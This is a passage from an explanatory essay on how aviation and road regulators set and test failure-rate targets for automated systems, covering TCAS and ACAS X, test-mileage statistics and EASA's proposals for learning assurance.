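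Even a modest rate of non-response uses up much of the system's benefit. Suppose that each crew has a one-in-ten chance of not responding, independently of the other, and that a pair with one unresponsive crew is as safe as a pair in which only one aircraft has TCAS. Using the simulated factors of 62 and 8, the remaining share of the collision risk is

(0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 62) + (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 8) + (0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.046.

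That reduces the risk by a factor of about 22, compared with 62 if crews always obeyed. On these rough assumptions, nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from crews who don't respond.

Some likely reasons why crews failed to comply are visible in Michalski and Drozdowski's data, although they did not study the question. They counted 1,256 initial advisories in over nine million flight hours, or about one in 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every ten years. Most level-off advisories also concern aircraft that were already about to level off 1,000 feet apart, as their controllers had planned. A pilot who carries on to the assigned altitude usually comes to no harm, and cannot tell from the sound of an advisory whether it is necessary.

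Training is uneven too. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots train only about 30% of the time for the rarer and harder advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

Some pilots responded wrongly because of the wording of the alert. Earlier versions of TCAS II told pilots to "adjust vertical speed" when they were supposed to reduce it. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes an Airbus A319 crew that heard this while climbing and climbed much faster, which led to a near-collision. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off." This simple fix was possible only because the system uses so few phrases that engineers could trace a pattern of mistakes to one of them.

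### When the autopilot flies the advisory

According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to enter the right climb or descent automatically in response to a collision warning, partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The crew can still take over.

If the autopilot starts the manoeuvre at once, it eliminates the five-second reaction time, during which an aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute would cover about 125 feet. It also makes the response consistent, so the aircraft is more likely to move as the other aircraft's system predicts. Eurocontrol's compliance figures don't separate aircraft with this function from the rest, so they can't show how much it helps in practice.

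Airbus has also developed a function that makes some advisories unnecessary. When a traffic advisory sounds as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot reduces the vertical speed before the closing speed can trigger an instruction to level off.

Having the aircraft follow a collision advisory automatically is close to a pure test of the argument for delegation, because the calculation and the instruction stay the same and only who carries it out changes. The pilot adds the ability to refuse an advisory that would cause a stall or another danger. An override preserves that ability without requiring the pilot to perform the normal response from memory once a decade.

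### ACAS X and its table of costs

TCAS II consists of many if-then rules, and changing one can affect alerts in seemingly unrelated situations. By the 2000s, its thresholds also produced many needless alerts in crowded airspace. For ACAS X, engineers described what they wanted to avoid and had a computer work out the instructions.

The work started with a probabilistic model of encounters, based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the United States. The main calculation for vertical advisories uses five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. It treats the other aircraft's future movements and the pilot's delay in responding as random. It assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

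The computer then works backwards from the moment of collision, when the penalty for each position is known. One second earlier, the penalty for an action is the average penalty for the positions it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, plus the penalty for any advisory. Repeating this step fills a table with a penalty for every combination of situation and action.

For example, suppose (the numbers are invented) that a collision costs 1 and an advisory costs 0.002. An intruder is 35 seconds away at almost the same height. Waiting one more second leaves a 0.1% chance of collision, because the system can still act later, and an immediate climb leaves 0.05%. Ignoring the cost of a later advisory, the comparison is

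- wait: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- climb: 0.0005 × 1 + 0.002 = 0.0025

so the system stays silent. Ten seconds later, waiting leaves a 2% chance and climbing 0.2%. Waiting now costs 0.02 and climbing costs 0.004, so the system advises a climb.

The sensors never give the exact situation in flight, so ACAS X keeps a set of possible situations with a probability for each. It averages each action's penalties from the table across these situations, weighted by probability, and picks the action with the lowest average. This takes very little time because all the heavy computation happened years earlier on the ground.

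Katz and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop ACAS X, say that the industry standard for the airliner version, DO-385A, supplies the logic in ordinary program code with a numeric lookup table for manufacturers. They describe neural networks as an experimental way to compress the table, and that research became an early subject for mathematical proofs about networks. Some trade articles say that the certified version runs a neural network, but they appear to confuse it with this research. Katz and colleagues also warn that logic learned directly by deep reinforcement learning is often brittle.

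ACAS Xa performed substantially better than TCAS II in simulations. On a US model of encounters, it was 20% safer, and on recorded US traffic it gave 65% fewer alerts. In European simulations, it reduced the remaining collision risk by 16% to 24% when both pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47% when one did not. Over 12 million simulated flight hours, it issued 638 resolution advisories, compared with 1,624 for TCAS II. TCAS II still did slightly better in some cases, including encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

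These results depend on how the simulated pilots behave. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that standard pilot models treat all encounters alike, so they may underestimate the risk in encounters where a real crew is unlikely to respond. Fewer needless alerts might also make pilots more willing to obey the rest, but a fixed pilot model cannot capture that benefit.

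### Silence near the ground

TCAS II does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Aircraft near an airport often pass close to each other on purpose, and the designers accepted less protection there to reduce needless alerts.

The airliner that collided with an Army helicopter near Reagan National on 29 January 2025 was in that band. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no instruction after it. The system worked as designed. Pilots learn not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the crew had to look for the helicopter out of the window at night.

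Wagner also presents simulations of possible improvements:

- In the circumstances of the accident, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier. It has the same height limits as TCAS II, so it would not have told the crew what to do.
- Lowering the limit for ACAS Xa to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%.
- Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version still in development, reduced the risk by more than half, even with the airliner's system unchanged.

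The presentation gives no figure for the needless alerts that a lower limit would add, which is the other half of the trade-off.

The collision-avoidance system was the last of several safeguards that day. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists the limits of both aircraft's collision-avoidance systems among the contributing factors. Clear limits on when a system gives instructions are better than unclear ones because pilots can learn when the instructions stop. But people are protected beyond those limits only if another safeguard takes over, and on that approach the main one was eyesight.

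A fault outside the collision-warning system can also stop its resolution advisories. Ground-proximity warnings take priority over them, and false satellite-navigation signals can set off a ground warning even when an aircraft is cruising far above terrain. The advisories then stay off until 10 seconds after the ground warning ends.

### What made obedience workable

Collision avoidance is a very narrow task. The system decides whether and how an aircraft should change its vertical speed, using a few measurements that can vary only within physical limits. Engineers can therefore simulate a large share of the situations it will meet. A general AI model accepts almost any text or image, and nobody can build a comparable simulation of everything a controller or driver might show it.

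TCAS II also has only 16 kinds of advisory. Pilots can practise each one until they no longer have to interpret it, whereas a language model can word the same advice in many ways, some of them ambiguous. Developers could fix this by making the model choose from the same short list, with fixed wording, but they would still not know how often it chose the wrong advisory.

For TCAS, researchers have estimated this kind of failure for decades and keep checking the estimates. Every aircraft broadcasts its resolution advisories automatically, and aviation agencies collect and study them. This slow work is useful because the logic stays the same for years. AI companies replace their general models every few months, so a failure rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. The rates measured so far are also far too high. When Chang and colleagues tested models on ground-control messages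 from Singapore, the best one got more than half of the messages at least partly wrong.

The remaining element is the rule that pilots must follow the advisory over the controller. A regulator could write the same rule for a general AI model now, but that would be dangerous. When pilots must obey at once, almost nobody catches a wrong instruction, so the chance of harm from bad advice is nearly as high as the chance that the advice is bad. Following the machine against other evidence would normally count as automation bias, but here airlines deliberately teach it. They can justify this only because the instructions had proved reliable in testing before they became compulsory.

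## How low the failure rate must be, and how much testing would show it

Anyone who wants an AI system to have the authority of a cockpit collision warning must state what failure rate is low enough and show that the system achieves it. Aviation regulators start from a fixed failure rate, while road policymakers mostly compare the system with a human driver. Either standard can require more testing than a developer could finish before the system enters service.

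### One failure in a billion hours

Airliner designers have to keep each fault that could cause a catastrophe below about one occurrence per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on airliner system safety, expresses this rate as an average probability per flight hour.

The number goes back to the accident record of the 1970s, as Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains. Aircraft worldwide had about four accidents per million hours, and roughly a tenth of those had to do with aircraft systems, which makes four per ten million hours. To improve on that, the industry aimed for less than one per ten million hours for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness adds the last step, which assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident:

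10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

An AI system that could crash the aircraft in only one way would therefore get a hundredth of the total allowance.

The failure rate must be as low as one in a billion per hour because a fleet flies so many hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at this rate, 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. In practice, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

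Railways use similar figures. For failures that could kill a group of people, European rail rules set a design target of a one-in-a-billion chance per operating hour. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a failure limit of one in a trillion.

Car makers have no equivalent number for software. Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how easily someone could control it. The result determines how rigorously they must develop and check the part (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). The control rating already accounts for human intervention, so engineers who overestimate what drivers can do will develop and check the part less rigorously.

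### As safe as which driver?

The other approach is to require a machine to be at least as safe as the person it replaces. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is about one death per three million hours of driving. This rate is more than 300 times the airliner limit for a single failure condition, so a self-driving car could match the average driver and still fall far short of aviation practice.

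People who want driverless cars on the road soon tend to favour a low safety benchmark. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the main argument for allowing them early, which is that they might become as safe as the average human driver sooner and save more lives overall. The main risk it gives is that a crash by an immature car could cause a public backlash strong enough to stop the industry.

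Careful drivers may prefer a benchmark that leaves out drunk drivers, and it would be much stricter. Kalra and Paddock cite 41% as the share of fatal crashes that involve alcohol. If drunk people drive only a small share of all miles, leaving out those crashes lowers the benchmark to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. British courts already judge human driving by almost the same phrase, so the standard works well for judging a single manoeuvre. For example, a car that passes a school bus with its stop arm out fails the standard, however good its average record, because a careful and competent driver would not do that. The standard is less useful as a numerical target because nobody records such drivers' mileage.

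In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns against relying on any single average. The human crash rate varies so much with conditions that a company can choose a comparison that makes its vehicles look safe, and a low total can hide a shift in risk from one group to another. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, and that machines driving the same distance kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would double.

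Human performance also changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that only matched the 1994 rate would have had a death rate almost 60% higher than that of human drivers in 2013.

A fixed limit avoids these difficulties, but it can rule out a machine that is much better than the people now doing the job. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. The choice of standard matters less in an airliner, because crews and their existing equipment are already so safe that "no worse than today" is also an extreme demand.

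### Three divided by n

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing in every hour, and the hours are independent. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). Testers want a run so long that a system with failure rate p would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 2.996, and p ≈ 3/n.

After n hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. A thousand failure-free hours would show that the rate is below three failures per thousand hours. Showing that it is below one per billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete them, and 1,000 aircraft would need about 340 years.

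The table applies the rule to several targets. The road rows use Kalra and Paddock's imaginary test fleet of 100 cars, which drive around the clock at an average of 25 mph.

| Claim to support | Failure-free running needed | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Urban train processor, 1 failure per trillion hours | 3 trillion hours | 340 million years with one unit |
| One airliner failure condition, 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years with one aircraft |
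| All airliner systems together, 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years with one aircraft |
| Road deaths, 1 per 10 billion miles | 30 billion miles | 1,400 years with 100 cars |
| Road deaths, average US driver in 2013 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| Reported road injuries, average US driver in 2013 | 3.9 million miles | 2 months with 100 cars |

The death rate in the fourth row, one per 10 billion miles, is about 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, uses this rate as an example of the demands that automated cars might face.

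Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death in n miles, the upper limit on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the cars must drive 435 million miles to support the same claim. With three deaths, they must drive about 710 million.

A safe car can also fail the test by bad luck. A car twice as safe as human drivers would still cause about 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars 20% safer than human drivers must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer, and cars 5% safer must drive 215 billion.

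They concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test driving them before putting them on sale. A fleet of 100 now looks small, since Waymo alone has covered 271 million miles without a driver, but many of those miles came from carrying passengers. Injury rates are much easier to check, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Early evidence about new vehicles will therefore nearly always concern injuries, and claims about deaths will rest on the assumption that deaths fall when injuries do.

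### Why fixing faults does not shorten the test enough

Developers repair each fault they find, so a system might improve faster than the 3/n rule suggests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined this possibility for NASA. The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures.

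They used data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failing on a given input was 98% after programmers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters. If that continued, 23 repairs would be enough. However, the remaining bugs cause failures more and more rarely, so they take longer to find. For the six programs, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

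The benefit of redundancy depends on whether the programs fail independently. If they do, two programs that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 will both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini explain why independence is unlikely. Some inputs are difficult for everybody, so an input that causes one program to fail is more likely than most to cause the other to fail, even when separate teams wrote them.

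Littlewood and Strigini also describe what a reasonable observer should expect from a clean record. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should put the chance that it lasts another s hours at

t ÷ (t + s).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, but only about one chance in a million of running another billion. An observer who starts with more confidence in the system can expect a longer run, but most of their final confidence then comes from that initial belief rather than from the test.

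A good development method gives only limited evidence that a system meets its target. If a company's last ten systems all met their targets, similar reasoning gives an 11/12 chance that the next one will too. The remaining 1/12 chance that it won't is very large compared with a target of one in a billion.

Both papers are more than 30 years old, and computers have become much faster. The extra speed helps most in testing systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input an hour, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need about 32 years of testing to meet their target. A thousand computers in parallel could now do that in 12 days. Faster computers help far less with a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second, because each hour of flight contains 36,000 inputs to test.

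Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought that their basic message still held. When tests are easy to simulate, they wrote, the doubt is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, although others often credited them with one. For systems that cannot meet the strictest targets, they advised openly setting a looser one, as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

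The airliner limit of one in a billion excludes software faults. For software, manufacturers follow strict development practices instead of demonstrating a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini called this an insufficient substitute, though they acknowledged that some people considered their account a caricature. Airliners' excellent safety record is the best defence of the practice, but that record comes from hand-written software and took decades of flying to build up.

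### Starting from earlier evidence

The 3/n rule does not use anything that engineers know about a system before the test. Its "95% confidence" means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, which is a weaker claim than a 95% chance that the system is good enough. To calculate the chance that a system is good enough, statisticians use Bayesian inference, which starts from a degree of belief and revises it as results come in.

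The danger is that an assessor starts with too much optimism. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, reduce it by asking assessors for very little. They state how confident they are that a car meets an ambitious engineering goal, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief. If the car misses the goal, it is only just worse than human drivers, and so as hard as possible to tell apart from a safe one. After n miles without a death,

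odds that the car is safe enough = starting odds × e^(n × (human death rate − goal)).

A 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1. The number of miles needed to get there depends heavily on the starting point.

| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Starting odds | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |

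The first and last rows come from Zhao and colleagues, and the middle row follows from the same formula. The middle figure is nearly equal to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, so in this model their calculation corresponds to starting with even odds.

Strong earlier evidence can therefore reduce the test driving needed by about three-quarters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, and above all a simple backup system, without machine learning, that engineers can check by conventional methods. The learned parts of the car, which engineers can't check that way, contribute least. These sources are sensible, but they would have to justify 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is a very demanding requirement.

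The reduction in required miles also disappears if somebody dies. Because a death is so unlikely in a car that meets the goal, it is strong evidence against the initial belief. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, more than three times what an assessor with no initial opinion would need.

Small doubts matter because the bad case can be so much worse than the good one. Strigini imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of one in 10 million per flight, while 10% turn out to have a risk of one in 100. For a passenger who can't tell which kind they are boarding, the risk is

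0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or about one in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the doubt. Improving the good models tenfold would change nothing noticeable, but evidence that even the bad ones stay below one in 10,000 would cut the passenger's risk to about one in 100,000. Regulators do better to ask what happens if the main claim is wrong than to ask for a smaller main claim. After that, safe operation under close monitoring gradually reduces the doubt.

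In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) criticises methods, including Zhao and colleagues', that give a car one failure rate for all roads and weather. His examples show that these methods can be too optimistic even when the car has had no accidents. The 3/n rule shows why. If 1% of 275 million death-free miles were in snow, the snow miles would support only an upper limit of about 109 deaths per 100 million miles, 100 times the overall limit. In an unusually snowy winter, passengers would then face a risk that the testers had barely measured.

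### What an update does to the record

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists software updates among the things that can break this assumption. Koopman notes that every update, perhaps one a week, could invalidate the miles driven before it. Even small changes can significantly shift a system's behaviour, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after a software update.

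Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks (these numbers are invented). The fleet reaches 275 million miles in just over a year, but no software version drives more than 20 million of them. If a version drives 20 million miles without a death, those miles alone support an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 14 times the human rate.

Starting again from zero each time is too harsh, because most updates leave much of the software alone and many repair known faults. How many of the old miles should count depends on how sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for an old version that had driven 69 million miles without a death:

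- If the engineers are certain, all the old miles count and the new version needs none of its own.
- At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million.
- At 80% certainty, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed in the first place.

The last result looks paradoxical. It arises partly because the calculation gives the old version separate credit for meeting the engineering goal but gives the new version none. Still, the difference between 80% and 99% shows that developers should put effort into analysing what an update can affect, which may reduce the test driving needed by more than the old miles do.

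Old evidence also counts for less when only the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. They have not yet extended the method to software updates.

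### A failure budget for advice

Setting a failure budget for a system that only advises requires adding two factors to the earlier formula for harm from bad advice: how often the system gives advice and how often an uncaught error causes harm.

harm per hour = advisories per hour × chance that an advisory is wrong × chance that nobody catches the error × chance that the error then causes harm.

Suppose two systems must meet the airliner limit of one catastrophe per billion hours, and that one uncaught error in ten leads to a catastrophe. One system issues an advisory every 10,000 hours, roughly how often European airliners get collision instructions. The other gives ten pieces of advice an hour, like a tool that helps a controller with routine clearances. The table shows the highest error rate each could have.

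| Share of errors that people catch | Advice every 10,000 hours | Advice ten times an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 30% | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 700 million |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

A fall in the catch rate from 90% to 30% makes the requirement seven times stricter, but moving from the left column to the right makes it 100,000 times stricter. How often a system gives safety-critical advice therefore affects the requirement far more than how alert its users are. A designer can relax the requirement more by limiting the system to rare, well-defined emergencies than by training its users.

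Collision avoidance also suits a machine because rare advice is easier to test. By the 3/n rule, showing that the error rate is at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 advisories without an error, which a realistic simulator could produce quickly. Showing that it is at most one in a billion would take 3 billion advisories without an error.

The budget covers only wrong advice. Missed warnings need a separate budget, based on how often real hazards occur and whether anyone would notice them unaided.

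Current general models fall far short of these figures. Even the best one got more than half of the Singapore ground-control messages at least partly wrong. A model with 97% accuracy would still make 30 errors in 1,000, and people would have to catch 99.7% of them before it could be used for the rare advice in the table. The intensive-care doctors, who had no deadline, stopped 83%.

### Comparing 97% accuracy with one in a billion

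Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes George Pappas, who chaired the US National Academies committee on the subject. He said that people in machine learning may be happy with "95 or 97 percent" accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for an error rate of one in a billion. Taken at face value, those error rates differ by a factor of 30 to 50 million. The committee's report notes that deep learning cut errors on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, from 26% to under 3%. Getting from 3% to one in a billion would take about eight more reductions by the same factor.

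Pappas's contrast shows how differently people in the two fields think, but benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions answered correctly, while an aviation target is a number of catastrophes per hour. To convert one into the other, an engineer needs to know how many decisions the system makes in an hour and how many of the wrong ones do harm.

Butler and Finelli show how to convert between wrong outputs per input and failures per hour in the simplest case, where every wrong output is a system failure. At ten inputs a second, a target of one failure per billion hours allows about one wrong output in 36 trillion. A 97% accurate system would make 1,080 errors an hour. No usable car fails that often, so most errors on single images must be harmless or corrected on the next image.

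Whether the next image corrects an error depends on the error's cause. Suppose two detectors each take ten images a second and score 97%, missing a pedestrian in 3% of images. If the first detector's misses are independent, its chance of missing the same person for a whole second is 0.03¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand trillion. If the second detector's misses are all people in a certain kind of coat, it may miss the same 3% of pedestrians in every image until the car hits them.

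The choice of test questions also affects the results. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told the same webinar that machine-learning researchers usually look at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where people could be hit. A benchmark full of hard cases can understate how well a system would perform on an ordinary day, and one without fog can greatly overstate how well it would perform on a foggy day.

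Developers can collect data that convert more directly into a failure rate. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor that either allows a car's planned path or intervenes, and count each decision as one trial. Reviewers then establish what the monitor should have done. A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so reviewers may have to simulate what would have happened without it.

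Test records also need to show whether the software intervened needlessly, which is annoying and sometimes dangerous, or failed to intervene when it should have, which can kill. Salako and Muhammad found that when records show only that the software failed, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

In their illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed ones, so it is right 99.992% of the time. With two misses in n decisions, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 6.3/n, which here is about one miss in 8,000 decisions. If the monitor made ten independent decisions a second, the 50,000 decisions would cover less than an hour and a half of driving, and a miss rate at that limit would mean more than four missed interventions an hour.

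## Assurance by design, proof and run-time checks

Nobody can run flight software for billions of hours before approving it, so aviation regulators have long relied on evidence about how engineers wrote it. Much of that evidence is unavailable when a system learns from examples. Several substitutes each support a different part of the claim that a system is safe.

### What tracing misses in a trained network

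Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers start with written requirements, such as "sound an alert when the time to closest approach is below 25 seconds". They link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check that code. They must also justify or remove any line of code that has no requirement behind it, which helps them find functions that nobody asked for.

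They also measure how much of the code the tests have run. The alert rule has two branches, one for times below 25 seconds and one for the rest, so covering it takes at least two tests. If a programmer has left in a third branch that silences the alert at an altitude of exactly zero, the measurement shows that no test reached it.

A trained network may contain millions of numbers, each contributing a little to many outputs, so nobody can link an individual number to a requirement. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage.

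Requirements for learned systems are also hard to make precise. "Detect any aircraft on the runway" is easy to write, but nobody can define in pixels what an aircraft looks like. The training examples define it instead, so a gap in the data is in effect a gap in the specification. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared existing aerospace standards with the way developers build learned systems, and set out what a new standard would need.

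### Learning assurance, from operating domain to aircraft

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, the planned work that justifies confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the result performs well enough on new inputs. A simplified version of one example in EASA's 2024 guidance, a visual landing guidance system, illustrates the steps. In this version, a network finds the runway in a camera image and shows the crew whether they are lined up with it.

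The developers first write down the operating domain, for example daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, and a distance of 0.5 to 5 kilometres from a paved runway. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), they must base the selection, collection and preparation of data on this domain.

Developers must next show that the data leave no gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains one approach that EASA suggests, which is to divide the domain into small boxes and check each one. Six quantities, such as distance, height and sun angle, with ten ranges each, give a million boxes. A camera that takes one useful image a second could in principle fill them in 12 days. Twelve quantities give a trillion boxes, which would take over 31,000 years. Developers can drop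 impossible combinations and merge boxes whose differences don't matter, but they must justify those choices.

Training takes place on the ground. Developers record the data, tools and settings, so that an investigator can later trace how they produced a particular version. They then freeze the network and test it on images they kept apart from training. EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs. For n independent test images, a simple limit of this kind, with 95% confidence, is

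true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(3 ÷ 2n).

If the network gets 1% of 10,000 test images wrong, its true error rate is at most about 2.2%. Reducing that margin of about 1.2 percentage points to 0.01 would take 150 million images. (When there are no errors, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit.) The formula also assumes that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the flights, and distribution shift undermines that assumption.

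Finally, engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may round numbers differently from the training computers. They then show that the network's behaviour has not got worse. After approval, the operator records data and watches for declining performance.

This is a sensible list, but a pilot can't learn how often a network is wrong from good records of how developers trained it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA similarly objects that the standard industry is drafting along these lines concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished product. The agency would prefer applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and then show that the installed system meets them.

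EASA seems to accept that learning assurance is not yet strong enough for tasks where errors are most dangerous. Aviation engineers grade software from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. At first, EASA will accept learned components only at grades C to E.

### EASA's levels and its proposed rules

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has. EASA (2026) set out the scheme for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision, Level 1 provides assistance, Level 2 makes automatic decisions under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

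These levels don't measure urgency. A tool that suggests a better route two hours ahead and a voice that calls "Climb" would both be Level 1, because both help a person decide. The separate assessment of how much harm a wrong output could do has to distinguish them.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for binding requirements on AI. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that continue to learn in service.

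On human factors, the proposal would require the system to explain its output to the user, support a shared picture of the situation, let tasks move between person and machine, and help people deal with errors. By EASA's definition, an explanation must come at an appropriate time, which for a collision warning means during training. EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that they ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" Asking this should expose claims like Boeing's assumption that pilots would counter MCAS within four seconds.

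Pilots' associations want firmer limits. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and that regulators should not grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their outputs. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) also says that humans must keep full control. The demand for transparency is well founded, but sole human authority fits poorly with collision avoidance, where pilots must follow the machine's instruction and are safer when they do.

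The proposal is not yet law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said it was due in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA expects to amend regulations including those on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services and aerodromes.

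EASA is developing its guidance faster than its rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. The paper is not binding, but EASA can already use its guidance to set special conditions for individual projects.

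Approvals may be slow. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

### What a proof about a network covers

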